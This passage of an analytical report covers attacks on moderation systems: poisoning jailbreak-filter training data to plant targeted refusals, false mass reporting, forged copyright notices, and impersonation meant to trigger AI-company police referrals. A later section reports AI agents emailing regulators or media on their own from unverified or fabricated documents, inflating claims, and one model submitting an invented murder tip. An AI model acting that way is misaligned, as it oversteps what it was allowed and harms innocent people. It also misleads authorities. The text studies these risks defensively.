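One precaution is to test each update on legitimate content that was not used in training. Nelson and colleagues tested individual messages this way. They trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared how the two versions performed on 50 others. They repeated this five times with different samples and rejected the message if it made the filter perform too much worse.

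This defense caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The defense did not catch focused attacks, because they damage the filter's judgment of a message that has not arrived yet and can't be included in the test.

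Chung and Mok found a similar limit for network filters. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) describes two attacks that get past a check against a stored collection of normal traffic. In tests on two signature systems, these attacks blocked between 10 and 100 per cent of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

An average false positive rate can also hide a narrow attack. Suppose an operator tests an update on 10,000 harmless requests, of which 50 are about law, and the poisoned filter blocks 49 of those 50 and nothing else. The overall rate rises by only 0.49 percentage points, which the operator might accept in exchange for catching new jailbreaks. Reporting the results by subject and format would expose the problem.

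However, no operator can list every company or person an attacker might choose. It would help to run the new filter alongside the old one on live traffic for a few days, without letting the new one block anything. Staff could then look at what the newly flagged requests have in common, without guessing the target beforehand. They would still miss a name that nobody mentioned during those days.

Changing the thresholds is a poorer remedy. Nelson and colleagues tried resetting SpamBayes's thresholds automatically after a dictionary attack. The filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the training messages.

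### Limiting and tracing contributors

An operator can also limit how much any one source contributes. A cap on message length would stop the dictionary attack, which needs tens of thousands of words per message, but not the much shorter focused attack. For Rapid Response, the operator could accept only one jailbreak per account. The attacker in the simulation would then have needed 18 accounts, a small obstacle on a free service but a larger one where each account needs a verified identity.

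Al Mamun and colleagues tested defences in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model on their own private data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The server can discard or play down changes that look unlike the others. One malicious participant planted targeted refusals despite several of these defences. The researchers explain that a model with safety training can already refuse, so extending refusals to a new topic takes only small changes, which don't stand out.

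For Rapid Response, checking the rewrites may be more useful than checking the contributors. The poisoned examples are plainly harmless questions, so a person reading them would see that they are not jailbreaks. At the 1 per cent level, about 60 of the 3,000 rewrites were poisoned, so a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 87 per cent of the time. The old filter can't do this check because it also classifies genuine new jailbreaks as safe, which is why the operator is retraining it.

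*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* recommends using trusted sources, which is sensible advice for someone choosing a dataset or an adapter. But checking where the data came from is of little use for collected jailbreaks, because even the genuine ones come from people trying to defeat the filter.

Records of where training examples came from are still worth keeping, because they help an operator repair a poisoned filter. If users complain that the filter has begun to block a subject, the operator can find the training examples on that subject, trace them to the original jailbreaks, remove all data from the accounts that sent them, and retrain. Meanwhile, the operator can go back to the previous version of the filter, though it will again miss the jailbreaks the update was meant to catch.

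## False reports and takedown notices

Platforms rely on users to report bad posts, so anyone can send a harmless post to the moderation system by lying about it. The false claim is the adversarial input, so the attacker doesn't need to alter an image or have access to training data. The person named in the report usually finds out when their post or account disappears.

*SoK*, a survey of research on online hate and harassment (Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, 2021), uses the term "falsified abuse flagging" for falsely flagging a post or account as abusive. The flag may trigger software that removes the post or suspends the account. The survey classes this as a kind of false reporting, which means deceiving a system or emergency service that exists to protect people. Swatting and falsified abuse reports are other kinds. A falsified abuse report comes with doctored evidence, whereas a flag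 may need only a choice from a menu. In the survey's example, a far-right group in Israel used Facebook's reporting tools to get a rival's account suspended and to report pictures of his children.

### How reports add up

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a mix of software and human reviewers to assess reports, according to an investigation by ProPublica. Companies rarely publish the details, so the rule below is invented. The software gives each report

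points = category × accuracy × age.

Category is 2 for hate speech and 3 for self-harm. Accuracy is the share of the reporter's past reports that moderators upheld, or 0.5 if there are none. Age is 0.2 for a reporting account less than a month old and 1 for an older one. The software adds up the points and hides the post when the total reaches 20. The table shows five sets of reports against the same harmless post.

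| Who reports the post | Category chosen | Points per report | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 annoyed readers with older accounts | Hate speech | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 6 | Stays up |
| 60 new fake accounts | Hate speech | 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 12 | Stays up |
| 20 older accounts working together | Hate speech | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 20 | Disappears |
| 14 older accounts working together | Self-harm | 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 21 | Disappears |
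| 8 older accounts with a good record | Self-harm | 3 × 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 | 21.6 | Disappears |

The rule doesn't depend on the post's content. Attackers need fewer accounts if they choose a graver category, and fewer still if they first build up a good record by reporting obvious spam. The age factor defeats the 60 new accounts, but an attacker can wait a month or buy old accounts. Meta (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that it thinks someone was storing as "pre-aged inventory". Their intended use is unclear, but they show that people produce aged accounts in bulk.

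A real system would probably run a classifier on the post or have a person review it. It would also use signals other than reports, and attackers can fake those too. On 18 January 2026, Instagram suspended or closed the accounts of more than twenty Serbian media outlets, organisations and individuals after a sudden influx of followers. Radio Evropa e Lirë's *Profilet e rreme në Instagram heshtin zërat kritikë në Serbi*, an Albanian-language report, found that the followers were fake. One outlet, Nova S, had gained more than 40,000 followers in a day earlier that month. Most of the accounts were back a day later, and Meta confirmed that it had restored those it had wrongly suspended. Journalists' associations suspect a deliberate attempt to limit the reach of independent media, though nobody has shown who sent the followers.

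### Networks that report critics

Meta began developing a policy against mass reporting in early 2021, and its enforcement reports contain the best-documented cases. In the first, a network in Vietnam falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, wrote that its members sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Meta had already removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, that mobilised members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

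Governments or their supporters also stood to gain in other cases. Meta removed a network in Russia that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations (Meta, 2022). *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) describes a Bolivian operation, linked to the government and ruling party, that combined false reports with fake accounts to try to silence the opposition.

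The most detailed account is in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022), which describes a network in Indonesia of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Its members accused people, mainly Wahhabi Muslims, of offences from bullying to terrorism. They replaced letters with numbers in posts about their targets to avoid detection. Sometimes they created an account in a real person's name, then reported that person as the impostor. A reviewer who compares the two accounts will see that one copies the other, but still has to work out which came first.

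The Vietnamese network relied mainly on real people's accounts and duplicates of them, so a platform can't solve the problem just by deleting fake accounts. It's hard to say how well these campaigns work, because Meta reports how many accounts it removed for false reporting but not how many posts and accounts its systems had wrongly taken down beforehand. Some Vietnamese critics were the subject of thousands of complaints, which might mean that the first few hundred had failed.

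Victims rarely know what caused a suspension, since an overcautious classifier and a wave of false reports would look the same to them. One person interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag content, had friends whose accounts were suspended after "hateful people" all reported them for spam or something else untrue. In 2026, advocacy groups including GLAAD launched a petition that partly blames bad-faith mass reporting for the loss of LGBTQIA+ accounts on Meta's platforms. QNews' *New global petition launched over Meta’s reported mass removal of LGBTQIA+ accounts* reports hundreds of affected accounts in more than 50 countries. Meta denied enforcing its rules by group and told reporters that the suspensions concerned sexual solicitation and adult content, according to Star Observer's *Meta Has Allegedly Suspended Hundreds Of LGBTQIA+ And Sexual Health Accounts*.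 Meta's internal records could probably show what caused the suspensions, and the petition asks the company to open its moderation systems to the public.

### Bans for sale

Some people sell false reports. In 2021, scammers charged $60 to get an Instagram account banned, often by claiming that it had posted about self-harm, and one then asked a victim for $3,500 to $4,000 to restore their account. Boing Boing's *Scammers promise to get anyone banned from Instagram for $60* (2021) summarises the Vice investigation that reported these figures. Sellers can ask far more for restoring an account than for banning it, so they have a reason to ban people even when no customer has asked them to.

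ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 from "banning and unbanning pages". A music manager lost an account that had earned him $15,000 to $20,000 a month. A model with nearly 8 million followers said she lost $300,000 in income and paid thousands of dollars for a restoration that never happened. OBN often picked people whose pictures came close to breaking the rules on nudity, which would make a false report more believable. He also used the trick from Indonesia, but with a copy of the victim's account that Instagram had verified. Sometimes he broke into the victim's account and posted offensive material himself, so the content really did break the rules.

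Meta acknowledged that OBN had short-term success but said he more often lied about being able to ban and restore accounts. Most of the evidence about his methods comes from him and from people he threatened. More than half a dozen of those people lost their accounts shortly after a threat. The timing is suggestive, but Meta declined to comment on most of the individual cases.

Meta supplied stronger evidence when it sued another seller, Idriss Qibaa. According to Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, the company alleges that Instagram disabled accounts the same day Qibaa submitted false reports, and in some cases restored them that day too. Meta had little reason to exaggerate how easily someone could fool its own system. Qibaa had boasted on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him monthly to keep their accounts. A court later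 sentenced him to 36 months in prison for extortion, money laundering, stalking and threatening messages, not for the false reports as such (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada's *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*).

Websites still sell mass reporting openly. Aaj Tak's *इंस्टाग्राम, फेसुबक और यूट्यूब*, a Hindi report, describes five that charge from 36 rupees (less than half a US dollar) for a basic service to 28,000 rupees for removing a Facebook group. One claims to use old accounts that look active and advises customers to report any sudden jump in the target's followers. Such a jump preceded the Serbian suspensions. Nobody has independently confirmed that these services work, and they may be defrauding their buyers.

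### Copyright notices from people who don't own the work

A copyright notice carries more legal weight than a flag. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a platform can avoid liability for what its users upload if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The platform doesn't have to verify who owns the work first, so an attacker can succeed by impersonating the owner.

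In a 2022 lawsuit, the game company Bungie alleged that a player had opened email accounts that looked like those of the firm handling its copyright claims, then sent YouTube 96 false notices against videos about Bungie's game *Destiny*. Some of the videos were on Bungie's own channel. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google alleged that two men had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, to get competitors' pages removed from its search results.

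YouTube's first copyright transparency report shows how many claims the company handles, but not how many are fraudulent. In the first half of 2021 it handled more than 700 million, about 99 per cent of them from Content ID, its automatic matching system. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent and won about 60 per cent of those disputes, overturning about 2.2 million claims. Most of these were probably bad matches, such as those music can trigger, rather than deliberate false claims. The figure also leaves out false claims that uploaders were afraid to dispute. YouTube reports that the form open to anyone is abused more than the tools it reserves for vetted rights holders.

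The DMCA lets the uploader reply with a counter-notice. The platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. That may be too late for a video about next week's election. The uploader also has to give a name, address and telephone number, which the claimant receives. A harasser who files under a false name can therefore get the victim's address. In 2019, YouTube sued a man who had used false notices to extort money from people who made *Minecraft* videos, and it suspected him of using the process to find an address for swatting. He settled for $25,000 and apologised.

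### Removing a picture that nobody has seen

Some services let victims report intimate images without handing over the picture. StopNCII, which a British charity runs for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down, for images of people under 18, compute a perceptual hash of the image on the person's own device. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating platforms compare it with what their users upload. A victim can therefore act before a threatened picture appears anywhere, without showing it to a stranger or reporting it separately to each platform. Hawkes and colleagues report that NCMEC's service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, which produced 89,000 hashes.

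A service that receives only the hash of a picture can't tell whether the picture is intimate. Someone could submit the hash of a campaign photograph or a competitor's advertisement. If the platforms using the service removed every match automatically, the picture would disappear from all of them, and nobody could find the false entry by reading the list, because it contains only hashes.

The platform can close most of this gap because it has the uploaded copy. StopNCII asks participating companies to remove matches that break their own rules on intimate images, so a reviewer has a reason to leave the campaign photograph up. The check works less well for someone who publishes nude pictures by choice. If an ex-partner or a rival submits hashes of an adult performer's work, the reviewer will see the kind of picture the list is for and can't tell from it whether the performer agreed to its publication.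 There seem to be no public figures on false submissions to either service, so it is unknown how often this has happened, if at all.

Sharing more information would create another risk. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities and their hashes. Given only a hash, it produced faces with recognisable hair, face shapes and other features. None was an exact copy, but the results were clear enough that the team recommends treating hashes almost as carefully as the original images. They propose cryptographic matching that would keep the hashes private, which would protect victims better but would probably make it even harder for outsiders to check the list.

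### Forty-eight hours

The US Take It Down Act, a 2025 law with the same name as NCMEC's service, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that the image was published without consent.

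The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise a platform that fails to comply. A platform that removes something in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a request is valid, *F* the expected penalty for ignoring a valid one, and *c* the cost of removing a harmless post. A platform that cares only about money will remove the post without checking when

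*pF* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *F* is $50,000 and *c* is $50 (made-up values), the platform will remove any item with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a valid case. If the FTC is likely to act on only 1 in 100 failures, *F* falls to $500 and the cutoff rises to about 9 per cent, which still strongly favours removal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the Take It Down Act defines what platforms must remove too broadly, and that small platforms will delete posts because they can't investigate in time. The Act provides no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false request. It doesn't require even the limited statement under penalty of perjury that the DMCA does. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against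 image-based abuse, supported the criminal provisions but warned that people would misuse the removal rule.

Supporters of the deadline cite a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her. With no deadline in place, her family spent about nine months trying to get them off Snapchat, which removed them after a senator's office intervened. Other people can save and repost a picture within minutes, so a careful two-week investigation protects the victim very little. The critics' worry is also weaker for plainly harmless posts than for nude pictures. A reviewer can see in seconds that a picture of a clothed politician is outside the Act, but two days may not be enough to find out whether an adult performer consented.

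The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject. No independent estimate of how many requests are false seems to have appeared in the Act's first months, so both the critics' predictions and the supporters' reassurances remain largely untested.

### Making false reports cost more

Giving more weight to accurate reporters would defeat careless attackers. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) offers some early support for this. On Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked each report, people who filed many reports also tended to have many upheld, and the paper concludes that users generally did not abuse the reporting system. However, the same correlation would appear if half of everyone's reports were wrong, and ordinary users' behaviour is a poor guide to organised campaigns.

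Weighting also makes it harder for new users to be believed. Under the invented rule, a woman who opens an account to report someone encouraging her to harm herself contributes 0.3 points, a ninth of what each of the eight well-prepared attackers contributes. A platform could reduce this problem by lowering the weight only of accounts with many rejected reports. Even then, someone who accurately reports slurs in a language the moderators don't understand would lose credibility when they reject those reports.

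A platform could instead count all reports from connected accounts as one. The 20 coordinated accounts in the table would then add 1 point in total. But friends who all report a real harasser may look just as coordinated, so the platform needs evidence beyond timing, such as a history of reporting the same unrelated targets.

Some platforms could let other users check reports. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) proposes showing each anonymised report to several verifiers, with fees from abusers covering part of the cost. If each verifier independently misjudged one false report in ten, the majority verdict of three verifiers would be wrong on 2.8 per cent of false reports. The errors would not be independent if the attackers' friends volunteered as verifiers, or if the verifiers shared a prejudice against the target. Honest victims would also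 have to let several strangers read about their abuse.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to suspend for a reasonable period the processing of notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn the person first. It must also consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

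This rule works against a single persistent liar, such as a business that reports its competitor every week. It works less well against a network, because a thousand accounts can send one false notice each, and none of them will have done so frequently. Forged copyright notices may also escape the rule, since the regulation's preamble treats a notice as manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that without substantive analysis. The warning and the high standard help protect honest reporters. Someone who is harassed daily by a gang may send many reports that moderators reject, and a stricter rule could block their reports when they most need help.

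Stricter measures against false copyright notices would also affect harassment victims. The DMCA already makes a sender liable for damages for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, but the target of the notice has to find the sender and prove what they knew. Requiring a deposit or proof of identity instead would deter some fraudsters. But HONR Network's *How to Report Online Hate and Hoax Harassment* advises people to use a copyright notice when a platform ignores their report and the abusive post contains their own photographs. A deposit would require them to put up money to get harassment removed.

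Identity checks also create a conflict between preventing malicious reports and protecting the people who report. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked platforms to prevent malicious flagging, and respondents also wanted flaggers' identities kept secret to avoid reprisals. A platform could verify the reporter privately and show the accused person only the claim. It should still accept reports from people other than the victim. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes bystanders who report serious threats without the target's knowledge, as well as "false flaggers" who report to intimidate.

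A right of reply would help people targeted by false reports, and the process could vary by type of content. If a platform wrongly restores an intimate picture, other people can copy it before anyone corrects the mistake, so the picture should stay down while a human reviewer examines the dispute. The platform can usually leave up a news photograph or a long-established creator's video during the review, because a false notice does its harm by keeping the post offline in the meantime.

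## Impersonation and planted evidence in AI reports to the authorities

A false report to a platform can lead to someone losing their account. AI companies also pass some users' conversations to the police, so an attacker who writes threats in another person's name might send police to that person's home. An AI agent that can send email might also report someone to the authorities after reading forged documents.

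### From a chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can lead to a police referral. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools first scan conversations. Trained staff then review flagged content, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

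Anthropic follows similar steps. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told its chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her messages, an employee read them, and the company told the police (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). She now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had been using Claude as a diary.

OpenAI now reports users to the authorities more readily, largely because of a case it did not report. In June 2025, its software flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI banned the account but made no report because it saw no credible and imminent risk. Police say the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February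 2026.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government later that month that OpenAI would now refer such an account to the police. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because someone planning an attack may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. That work had begun several months before the letter, so the shooting can't have prompted all of it. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would better detect banned users who return, since it had missed the attacker's second account.

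OpenAI's referrals seem to have risen sharply. The company had typically made about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. It says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as before. OpenAI has not said what came of these referrals, so the figure doesn't show how many concerned a real danger. The company plans to publish its first report on the subject in early 2027.

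*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that US and Canadian laws allow companies to disclose a user's information in an emergency but don't require it. The pressure to report comes from lawsuits instead. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven against OpenAI, and British Columbia has also sued the company.

Anthropic's stated standard is broader than OpenAI's in one respect. Its privacy policy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, allows disclosure that the company believes is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how quickly, or against what threshold. OpenAI has described its stages in more detail, but its account also omits the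 structured criteria.

### Threats in someone else's name

Suppose a woman's former partner still knows her chatbot password. He signs in and writes, as her, that she has bought a gun and will shoot her manager on Friday. Without the password, he could open a new account under her name and mention her address, or use her unlocked laptop while she is out of the room.

This would be a form of swatting in which the company, rather than the attacker, contacts the police. Officers might give its report more weight than an anonymous call. But the attacker can't be sure that the company will report anything, and a referral usually takes longer than a phone call. In August 2026, a man told Claude on a Friday that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. Someone who wants armed officers at a house right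 away would probably still phone. The chatbot might suit an attacker who wants the victim to face a criminal investigation, with a written record that seems to prove the threat.

The table is an inference from how these stages work, since neither company has published a test of its process against impersonators.

| Stage | What it can check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Whether the words resemble a threat | Who typed them, and whether they are true |
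| Human review | Whether the threat is part of a story or out of character for the account | Whether a sudden change means a crisis or an intruder |
| Structured assessment | How specific and urgent the threat is, and whether sign-in records look unusual | Whether the gun exists, or who was at a familiar device |
| Police inquiry | Identity, address, weapons and the person's own explanation | Who typed the messages, if the attacker used the victim's device and left no other trace |

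In its description of referrals, OpenAI doesn't say whether staff first check for a hijacked account. Reading the conversation closely won't reveal a careful forgery, because the attacker can supply a target, a weapon and a date. A forged threat could have met even OpenAI's older, stricter criteria. The more flexible criteria probably put more people who were venting or writing fiction at risk of referral, but make little difference to an impersonator.

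A company also can't confirm most of what a user claims. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend and that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to the Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). OpenAI still had good reason to report him, because he had recorded the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. He later pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill.

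Human reviewers also wrongly clear flagged accounts. A woman suing OpenAI claims that its software flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that OpenAI restored it after a human review, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. Police arrested him months later.

A South Korean case shows how an AI company's report can lead to a police search of someone's home. On 24 November 2026, a man threatened in a Claude chat to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. The company sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. The police traced his internet address and checked it against other details, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Eight days after the chat, officers searched his apartment, with a tactical unit on standby.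 They found no explosives, and he said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke.

This man did write the messages. But an internet address identifies a connection rather than the person using it, so a visitor who wrote the same threat over his Wi-Fi could have led the police to the same apartment.

These news reports describe no confirmed case of impersonation. The users in the San Francisco and South Korean cases said they had been joking, and the woman in Florida reportedly said she was writing a diary. This is weak evidence that impersonation hasn't happened, because the press has covered only a handful of OpenAI's 200 or more referrals, and police who cleared the victim of a hijacked account would have little reason to announce it.

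An impersonator could also do harm without involving the police. OpenAI says it will let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and may pause an account after this happens several times. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. A classmate with a teenager's password might be able to trigger both the pause and the alert.

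### Agents that contact the authorities themselves

In the cases above, employees decided whether to contact the police. An agent with an email account can do so without asking anyone. In 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for its Claude 4 models. It showed that Claude might report users to the authorities if it saw evidence of wrongdoing and its instructions told it to "take initiative". Anthropic cautioned that this could misfire if users gave such agents "incomplete or misleading information", in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*

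The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to see whether other models behaved the same way. Each tested model works as an internal auditor at Veridian Healthcare, a fictional company that is faking the results of a drug trial. It reads four internal documents, each more incriminating than the last, as dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion* describes. In one version of the test, the model can write logs and send emails, and is instructed to act boldly and follow its conscience. Another model reads the records and counts attempts to contact government agencies or the media, but not emails to the company's own staff.

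| Model | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 100% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just under 75% | About 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 45% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Just over 25% | 0% |

In this version, the models contacted the government in 77.8 per cent of all runs. Browne later reported that Grok 4 always contacted the authorities, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*.

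Willison repeated the test with a few models, giving each model all four documents at once. Claude Opus 4 emailed the US drug regulator about at least 12 "confirmed" deaths, although the documents were its only evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote to the company's own compliance and legal officers and mentioned seven deaths. The totals may differ because the documents give different figures, but an official who received only one of these emails would not know about the other total.

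Willison thinks the instruction to act boldly explains most of the behaviour. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), which tested agents on a wider range of staged misconduct, partly supports him. Instructions to act morally made reporting much more common, while more complicated tasks and a detailed workflow made it less common. Reporting rates also varied widely between model families, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

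The testers invented the evidence in all of these experiments, so the results show that agents will act on fabricated evidence, which is what an attacker needs. They don't show whether an agent would check the evidence if it could. In the version Willison reproduced, the agent had only a log and an email client, so it had no records to compare with the documents.

Researchers could run a better test by planting a forged memo that accuses a named manager and giving the agent access to genuine records that contradict it. They could then count how often the agent checked the records, reported the manager anyway, and mentioned the conflict in its report. They would also need cases in which the accusation was true, because otherwise an agent that never reported anyone would get a perfect score.

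Such an attack could start with a file in a shared folder or an attachment to a support ticket. The attacker needs an agent that reads the material, can email outsiders and has instructions that encourage it to act. Few companies are likely to give an auditing agent all three. O'Reilly knew of no case outside research when writing *Whistle Blowing Models*, after Anthropic had announced its findings. Newer models can still take an employee's side in a staged dispute. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped a worker blow the whistle about a safety concern.

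An agent can also make a false report without any forged evidence. During an Anthropic test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form and claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

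The tip never reached investigators because the site had marked it as spam. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If the tip had got through and named a real person, detectives might have spent more than two months investigating that person based on an invented witness's account.

An agent can also misread a harmless situation. CBS News describes a simulation in which a Claude agent running a vending machine business saw money still leaving an account it considered closed, so it drafted an email reporting a "cyber financial crime", which was never sent.

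### Missing a danger or reporting an innocent person

The two possible mistakes harm different people. If a company doesn't report a real plan, the victims may die. If it reports someone harmless, that person may be searched or arrested, or lose their job, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous.

Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 conversations a year, and ten of the people who wrote them will go on to attack someone. These figures are made up to compare a strict referral rule with a looser one.

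| Rule | Future attackers reported | Future attackers missed | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Loose | 8 | 2 | 200 |

The looser rule leads to the discovery of three more attackers, but also to police action against 180 more people, or 60 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if officers knocked and asked a few questions, but fewer would if every report led to a raid. The right rule for the company therefore depends partly on how the police respond. Under either rule, the "other people" include victims of impersonation.

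Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police should decide whether a threat is credible, according to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026). He suggests that AI companies report suspicious activity to federal investigators, as banks do. The law professor Ryan Calo points out that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has a duty to warn them.

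Marple's argument is stronger when impersonation is possible, because the police can interview people and examine devices, while a company sees only its own records. The police may also know things the company doesn't. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A referral could have added to what they knew, though the earlier visits also show that police attention doesn't always prevent an attack. Calo's comparison is weaker here because a company, unlike a therapist, may not know who it is dealing with.

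OpenAI has argued that reporting too many people causes harm, such as the distress of a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. In one hard case, a Texas teenager had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. That outcome doesn't prove the decision was right, because a report might have been reasonable even if he never intended to act.

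Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime" policing without due process. He notes that in the San Francisco case the company reported a user and then refused to show the police the user's actual messages, citing its policy. Anthropic was the target of the threat it reported, which gives it a stronger motive to report and makes an outside check on its judgment more important.

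### Checks before and after a report

The simplest safeguard for agents is to require a person's approval before they email anyone outside the organisation. That person should open the original records, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will see the forged evidence presented as fact. A dishonest manager could use this step to block a true report, so the agent's concerns should go to a compliance officer or another person who doesn't answer to the accused.

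Chatbot companies already have people review threats before a referral, but those reviewers need more than the text. Sign-in records could show a new device, an unfamiliar location or a password change shortly before the threats began. Reviewers should also be suspicious of a new account whose messages carefully spell out its owner's full name and address. None of this would help if the attacker used the victim's own laptop. A real offender could also sign in from an unusual place to blame a hacker later. Reviewers who see signs of a hijacking should therefore still refer an urgent threat, but warn the police that the account holder may be a victim.

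The report should separate what the company observed from what it concluded. It can state that a particular account sent certain messages at certain times, that the company has not confirmed who wrote them, and that it doesn't know whether the gun exists. It should include the messages and enough context to show whether they were part of a story or an argument. Sending more of the conversation exposes more of the user's private life, but without the messages officers have to rely on the company's reading of them. Stating the doubt clearly could lead officers to phone first or send fewer people, but they might then respond too slowly to a real threat.

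OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but it describes no way to contest a police referral. The company could tell the person about the referral once that would no longer endanger anyone or harm an investigation. It could then show them what it sent and pass any correction to every agency that received the report. It should also keep the sign-in records after closing the account, because they may be the only evidence that someone else wrote the threats. Someone who has never been a customer would need the same right if an attacker opened an account in their name.

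## Threat models, testing and system design

Before building a moderation system, designers have to decide which attackers to plan for. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want.

### What published threat models cover

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, a paper on how encrypted services could still detect child abuse, Levy and Robinson (2022) considered attackers who deliberately cause false positives. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson held a similar post at the intelligence agency GCHQ, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

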